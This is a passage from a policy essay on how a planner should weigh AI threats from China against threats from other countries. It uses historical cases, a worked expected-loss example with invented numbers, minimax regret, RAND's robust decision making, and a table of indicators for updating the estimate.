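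Preparations can also be useful against an enemy nobody expected. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 used Gulf bases built mostly in the 1980s, when planners feared a Soviet invasion through Iran. Those bases would look like a waste if they were judged only by whether the Soviet Union invaded.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

British planners had time to change their minds because Germany published its naval laws and a battleship took about three years to build. Britain adopted its new standard fourteen years after the first of those laws. AI changes much faster. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by more than 95 percent in three years. Intelligence agencies also find improvements in algorithms harder to track than battleships.

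The closest naval parallel is HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906. It was so much better than earlier battleships that Britain's large lead in older ones counted for much less, and Germany could compete on more equal terms. A new training method could similarly reduce the value of a lead in AI chips, and a planner might have months rather than years to respond.

Governments can also change some AI policies quickly. The US government published a plan to ration chips to most of the world and dropped it within four months. Other choices take much longer to reverse, including where to build data centres, how to secure them and which allies to risk offending.

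Britain and the United States were also able to correct their worst mistakes. The Royal Navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys in 1917, the Pentagon bought more drones during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and American computer makers got the minimum chip prices removed in 1991. Some mistakes with AI might be impossible to correct. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a country that lost control of a superintelligence, or faced a rival with a decisive lead, might not get a chance to revise its plans.

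That possibility does not automatically favour the single-rival model. China could gain a permanent lead, but Russia could also start a nuclear war because it feared losing its deterrent, and both harms would be irreversible. History is a poor guide to mistakes with irreversible results because both powers in these cases survived their mistakes. A planner who studied only these cases would conclude that there is usually time to recover.

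## How should a planner choose when the main threat is uncertain?

A planner who does not know which countries will do the most harm can make two errors. The first is to plan for a single rival when the wider set of countries matters more. The United States might protect its lead over China but leave data centres within reach of Iranian missiles, chip factories dependent on a few Japanese suppliers and hospitals vulnerable to hackers using free AI models. The second is to plan for the wider set when the rival matters more. The United States would use up its money, its officials' time and its allies' patience on many smaller dangers while China caught up.

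Earlier powers made both errors and usually recovered. Which error a planner should fear more depends on how likely each is and how much harm it would do.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a planner can choose among three policies with the same budget. The rival-only policy spends everything on staying ahead of China. The broad policy divides the money among threats from China and many other countries. The mixed policy spends the largest share on China but also pays for backup suppliers, spare computing capacity and security against weaker states. The table gives the total loss from each policy.

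| Policy | Loss if the rival is the main threat | Loss if the wider set is the main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Rival-only | 10 | 60 |
| Broad | 40 | 20 |
| Mixed | 25 | 30 |

Even the right policy has some loss, because export controls cost sales and no defence stops everything. If *p* is the probability that the rival is the main threat, the expected losses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rival-only:} \quad & 10p + 60(1-p) = 60 - 50p \\
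\text{broad:} \quad & 40p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 20p \\
\text{mixed:} \quad & 25p + 30(1-p) = 30 - 5p
\end{aligned}$$

The broad and mixed policies are equally good when 20 + 20*p* = 30 − 5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4. The mixed and rival-only policies are equally good when 30 − 5*p* = 60 − 50*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3, or about 0.67. The broad policy is therefore best when *p* is below 0.4, the mixed policy when it is between 0.4 and 0.67, and the rival-only policy when it is above 0.67.

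A planner who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China is the main threat should still choose the mixed policy, because its expected loss is 27, compared with 30 for planning for China alone. Ignoring the other countries is the more damaging mistake in this example, so thinking that China is probably the main threat is not enough to justify planning for it alone.

The mixed policy is best only if the government runs it well. If dividing the effort left two half-finished programmes, that could easily add 5 to both of the policy's losses. The mixed policy would then not be best at any value of *p*. The broad policy would be better when *p* is below about 0.57, and the rival-only policy would be better above that.

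### How much is better intelligence worth?

At *p* = 0.5, the mixed policy is best, with an expected loss of 27.5. If the planner could learn which threat was the main one before choosing, the loss would be 10 for the rival and 20 for the wider set, an average of 15. Perfect information would therefore reduce the expected loss by 12.5, or almost half.

Real intelligence is worth less because it is sometimes wrong. Suppose an agency's report names the right threat 80 percent of the time. The planner should follow it. Doing so lowers the expected loss to 22, so the report is worth 5.5. A report that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because it moves *p* only to 0.6 or 0.4, and the planner can do no better than the mixed policy at either value.

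Information is also worth less as the planner becomes more certain. At *p* = 0.9, even perfect information is worth only 4. Intelligence agencies therefore help most when opinion is divided and when they look for evidence strong enough to change the decision.

### Minimax regret

Nobody has a reliable value for *p*, but a planner can compare the policies without one by using regret, which is how much more a policy loses than the best policy for the situation that turned out to be real. If the rival is the main threat, the lowest possible loss is 10 and the mixed policy's loss is 25, so its regret is 15.

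| Policy | Regret if it is the rival | Regret if it is the wider set | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival-only | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Broad | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Mixed | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the planner chooses the policy with the smallest worst regret, which is the mixed policy. Savage (1972) gives the classic account of the rule in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, where he calls regret "loss".

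Savage insists on comparing regrets instead of raw losses. Suppose a war over Taiwan would add 100 to every policy's loss if the rival is the main threat. A planner who looked only at the worst raw losses would now choose the rival-only policy, although that policy would not prevent the war. The regrets would stay the same because the war adds equally to every policy's loss, and a disaster that no available policy can prevent gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

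Savage thought the rule was reasonable when people are vague about the probabilities and the worst regret of the chosen option is small compared with the worst regrets of the serious alternatives. The example roughly fits, since 15 is much less than 30 or 40. But the rule ignores good evidence. Savage imagines an even-money bet that American cars will have given up internal combustion engines by 1970. Almost anyone would bet against it, but someone following the rule would toss a coin, because either side of the bet could lose the same amount. Likewise, a planner who was 95 percent sure that China was the main threat would be foolish to keep the mixed policy just to follow the rule. In the preface to the later edition, Savage lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

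Another objection, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the choice among the old ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose officials add a fourth policy that ignores China, with a loss of 60 if the rival is the main threat and a net gain of 5 if the wider set is. The mixed policy's worst regret rises to 35, while the broad policy's stays at 30, so the rule now favours the broad policy. An agency that wanted the broad policy could get it by proposing an extreme alternative that nobody would adopt.

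### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents a method, developed at RAND, that uses regret without relying on a single worst case. The method is designed for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely different events are, or which outcomes are best. People in the debate over AI rivals disagree about all three.

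Analysts first list the available policies, the uncertain factors outside the planner's control, and several ways to judge success. A computer then tests the policies in hundreds to millions of possible futures. For policy *j* in future *f*, judged by measure *m*, it calculates:

$$\text{Regret}_m(j,f) = \max_{j'}\left[\text{Performance}_m(j',f)\right] - \text{Performance}_m(j,f)$$

A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. Analysts using RAND's method look for a policy with small regret in most futures and by most measures. They then search for futures in which it fails, revise it and test it again. Savage's rule would reject a policy because of very high regret in one future, but RAND's method lets planners accept that risk if they know about it and consider it unimportant.

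A robust policy often includes instructions for changing course. Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They did better with a strategy that set an environmental target but relaxed it if costs grew too high.

For AI, analysts could vary the gap between free models and the best ones, the chance that an ally withholds supplies, and China's response to chip controls. They might find that a policy worked well unless free models were close to the best ones and allies had lost trust in American access. Officials would then know to watch those two things. In defence, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to American munitions, and *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019)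 recommended it for planning future Air Force capabilities.

The method's main weakness is that the computer tests only the futures that somebody thought to include. An essay on AI futures republished by Kritik Bakış illustrates the problem. In it, Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask whether superintelligence is achievable, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers combine to give eight worlds. They want officials to plan for the most likely one, then check which policies work in several worlds, which are reversible, and which would do damage if the forecast were wrong.

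This is sensible advice, but none of the three questions is about whether other countries can interrupt American AI. A policy could pass the test in all eight worlds and still leave the United States exposed to a Dutch embargo or a Russian attack. Sullivan and Feldman would add other countries to the framework if those countries became important at the frontier, but this leaves out countries that can do harm without reaching it. A fourth question about those countries would double the number of worlds to sixteen.

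### Treating a state as an enemy can make it one

The worked example assumes that the threat stays the same whatever the planner does. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that American warnings about China can create the race they describe. AI companies address these warnings to Washington, but officials in Beijing hear them too. If Chinese leaders believe that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they have good reason to catch up by any means, or to stop everyone else by seizing Taiwan or disrupting chip production. Americans would then take China's response as proof that the warnings were right.

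As evidence, Werner cites two Chinese measures that she presents as retaliation for American controls: restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. The export restrictions are the better evidence, because the fund was China's third in a decade and Beijing might have created it anyway.

Suppose the rival-only policy makes China hostile enough to raise that policy's loss from 10 to 20 when the rival is the main threat. The policy would then be best only if *p* were above about 0.86, not 0.67. The planner might also mistake China's increased aggression for evidence that the policy was justified, even if the policy had caused it.

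Broad planning can also make enemies, and it risks offending more countries than planning against one rival. If allies' resentment raised the broad policy's loss from 20 to 30 when the wider set is the main threat, the mixed policy would be at least as good as the broad one in both situations. The Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 order both risked this kind of resentment. A planner can stock spare parts, arrange backup suppliers and improve laboratory security without accusing any country, so these measures prepare for trouble from an ally without making it more likely.

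### Losses that cannot be reversed

A planner who can change course later should be less willing to make a permanent choice now. Suppose that the losses in the example build up evenly over five years and that the truth becomes clear after one year. The government can leave the mixed policy at no cost but can never leave the rival-only policy, perhaps because it has built all its data centres in a few places and driven away its partners. Starting with the mixed policy and then switching to the right one gives an expected loss of:

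$$\tfrac{1}{5}(30 - 5p) + \tfrac{4}{5}\left[10p + 20(1-p)\right] = 22 - 9p$$

The rival-only policy is now better only if *p* is above about 0.93.

But the harm from waiting can also be irreversible. If a lead of a few months decides the contest with China, the planner's country could lose for good during the first year, while it was still hedging. The calculation then fails, because switching later would not recover the lead. A planner therefore has to ask which loss would become permanent first. If a theft of model weights seems likely to happen sooner than a Chinese breakthrough, the planner should put security before speed.

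### Does protection against one threat help against another?

The cost of a mixed policy depends on how much its parts overlap. Some measures protect against both China and other countries, some protect against only one, and a few reduce one threat while making the other worse.

| Measure | Effect on the threat from China | Effect on threats from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Security that stops routine espionage | Forces China to use a top-priority operation | Keeps most weaker states out |
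| Backup suppliers for chip materials | Helps if a Taiwan crisis interrupts trade | Helps if an ally withholds supplies |
| Spare data centres in several places | Makes sabotage harder, but gives spies more sites to enter | Limits the damage from missiles or a quarrel with a host |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Slows some Chinese developers | Does little against hackers with free models |
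| Missile defences in the Gulf | Does very little | Protects sites from Iran |
| Chip caps on friendly countries | May close smuggling routes | May turn partners against Washington |

If the planner chose measures from the first three rows and saved 5 in each situation, the mixed policy would be best for any *p* between 0.2 and about 0.78. Hedging can therefore be attractive over most of the range even when the overlap is not large.

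In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a related case for treating resilience and risk management as core parts of AI competition. Resilience helps against any opponent, but a country could have very reliable data centres and still fall behind.

Davis (1989) suggested a similar mixture in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened. He combined a core strategy with one to shape the future and another to hedge against uncertainty. For AI, the core strategy could be to keep the lead over China. Talks and shared benefits could shape the future by giving other states less reason to become hostile, and backup suppliers and data centres could serve as the hedge.

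### The case for concentrating on China anyway

The argument for the rival-only policy begins with China's unusual position. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat argues that AI sovereignty means being able to build and run foundational systems, not just having access to them, and that power is concentrating in the United States and China. As a former British security minister, he has no obvious reason to play down Britain's role. China is also best placed to worsen other threats, because it can supply weaker states with chips, models and stolen technology.

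If a lost lead would be permanent, the invented numbers are also too low for the danger from China. Suppose the broad policy's loss when the rival is the main threat doubles to 80 and the mixed policy's doubles to 50, while the rival-only policy's stays at 10. The rival-only policy is then best whenever *p* is above about 0.43. Its worst regret is 40, the same as the mixed policy's, so minimax regret is no longer a reason to hedge.

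Focusing on one main adversary also has practical advantages. It lets a government tell its agencies what comes first, when they might each choose the threat that suits their existing budget if they had twenty to pick from. Werner, who opposes the race, concedes that competition with China is practically the only argument that wins support from both American parties. Without that argument, Congress might not pay for power stations and laboratory security that would also help against other countries.

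These are strong reasons to put China first when allocating money and attention, but they do not show that other precautions are worthless. Tugendhat describes who can build AI but does not address who can damage it. If a few months could decide the contest, delays caused by other countries also matter more. The case for concentrating on China is therefore weakest when other precautions are cheap. If a second chemical supplier costs very little and could prevent a six-month delay, even a planner who cares only about China should pay for it.

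### Which signs should change the choice?

A planner should decide in advance what evidence would change *p*, before anyone has a policy to defend. The best evidence is hard to fake and much more likely in one situation than in the other.

| Sign | Effect on *p* | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing puts most of the country's compute into one frontier programme | Raises it | Strong evidence, because this would be costly and hard to hide |
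| Chinese output of advanced chips rises much faster than expected | Raises it | Good evidence of capability, weaker evidence of intent |
| China steals the weights of an unreleased American model | Raises it | Strong if investigators can identify the thief |
| Several supplier countries adopt matching limits on sales to the United States | Lowers it | Strong, because their companies would lose money |
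| A weaker state attacks an American AI site in peacetime | Lowers it | Stronger than Iran's strikes, which came during a war |
| Hackers from a weaker state use a free model to cause a national emergency | Lowers it | Strong if AI clearly made the attack possible |
| Russia or North Korea puts nuclear forces on higher alert because of American AI | Lowers it | Moderate, because the alert could be a bluff |

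Some events make both threats worse. A free Chinese model that matched the best American ones would show that China had caught up and would give hackers everywhere a better tool. The planner should raise the estimated losses in both situations and recalculate, rather than adjust only *p*, which might hardly change.

The size of each update depends on how well the sign separates the two situations. If *L* is how many times more likely the sign is when the rival is the main threat, the new probability *p*′ follows from:

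$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *p* starts at 0.5, a sign that is twice as likely when the rival is the main threat raises it to 0.67, where the rival-only policy becomes as good as the mixed one. A sign that is one and a half times as likely when the wider set is the main threat instead lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.4. Two newspaper stories based on the same intelligence report count as one sign. Chinese retaliation for an American export rule should count for little, because Beijing would probably retaliate whichever threat is the main one.

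Reviews every four years, the usual interval for American defence strategies, are too slow for a technology in which countries may be only a few months apart. Reviews every six months would be more sensible, with an extra review within days of any sign in the table. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly urges leaders to be ready to change their plans if events overtake them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, wants planners to assume that forecasts will fail, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Driving in the Dark*. He favours equipment and organisations that can adapt quickly over attempts to improve long-range predictions.

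A planner should not change policy every time a review finds that *p* has crossed a threshold. If moving from the mixed to the rival-only policy carries a penalty of 3 units, the planner should wait until *p* reaches about 0.73 instead of switching at 0.67. Otherwise a few ambiguous reports could force companies and allies to switch back and forth between rules.

Government agencies may resist reopening the question. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how American military services negotiate a set of official scenarios and then avoid changing them, because a new scenario could threaten somebody's programme. Doubts also disappear as reports move up an organisation, because junior analysts know which sources are weak but senior officials receive a summary. A cabinet secretary might therefore see a 70 percent estimate and choose the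 rival-only policy without learning that half of the analysts thought 50 percent was just as reasonable. Popper recommends letting leaders examine the evidence behind a summary and building challenges into the planning process from the start, since analysts who raise doubts late risk angering their colleagues.
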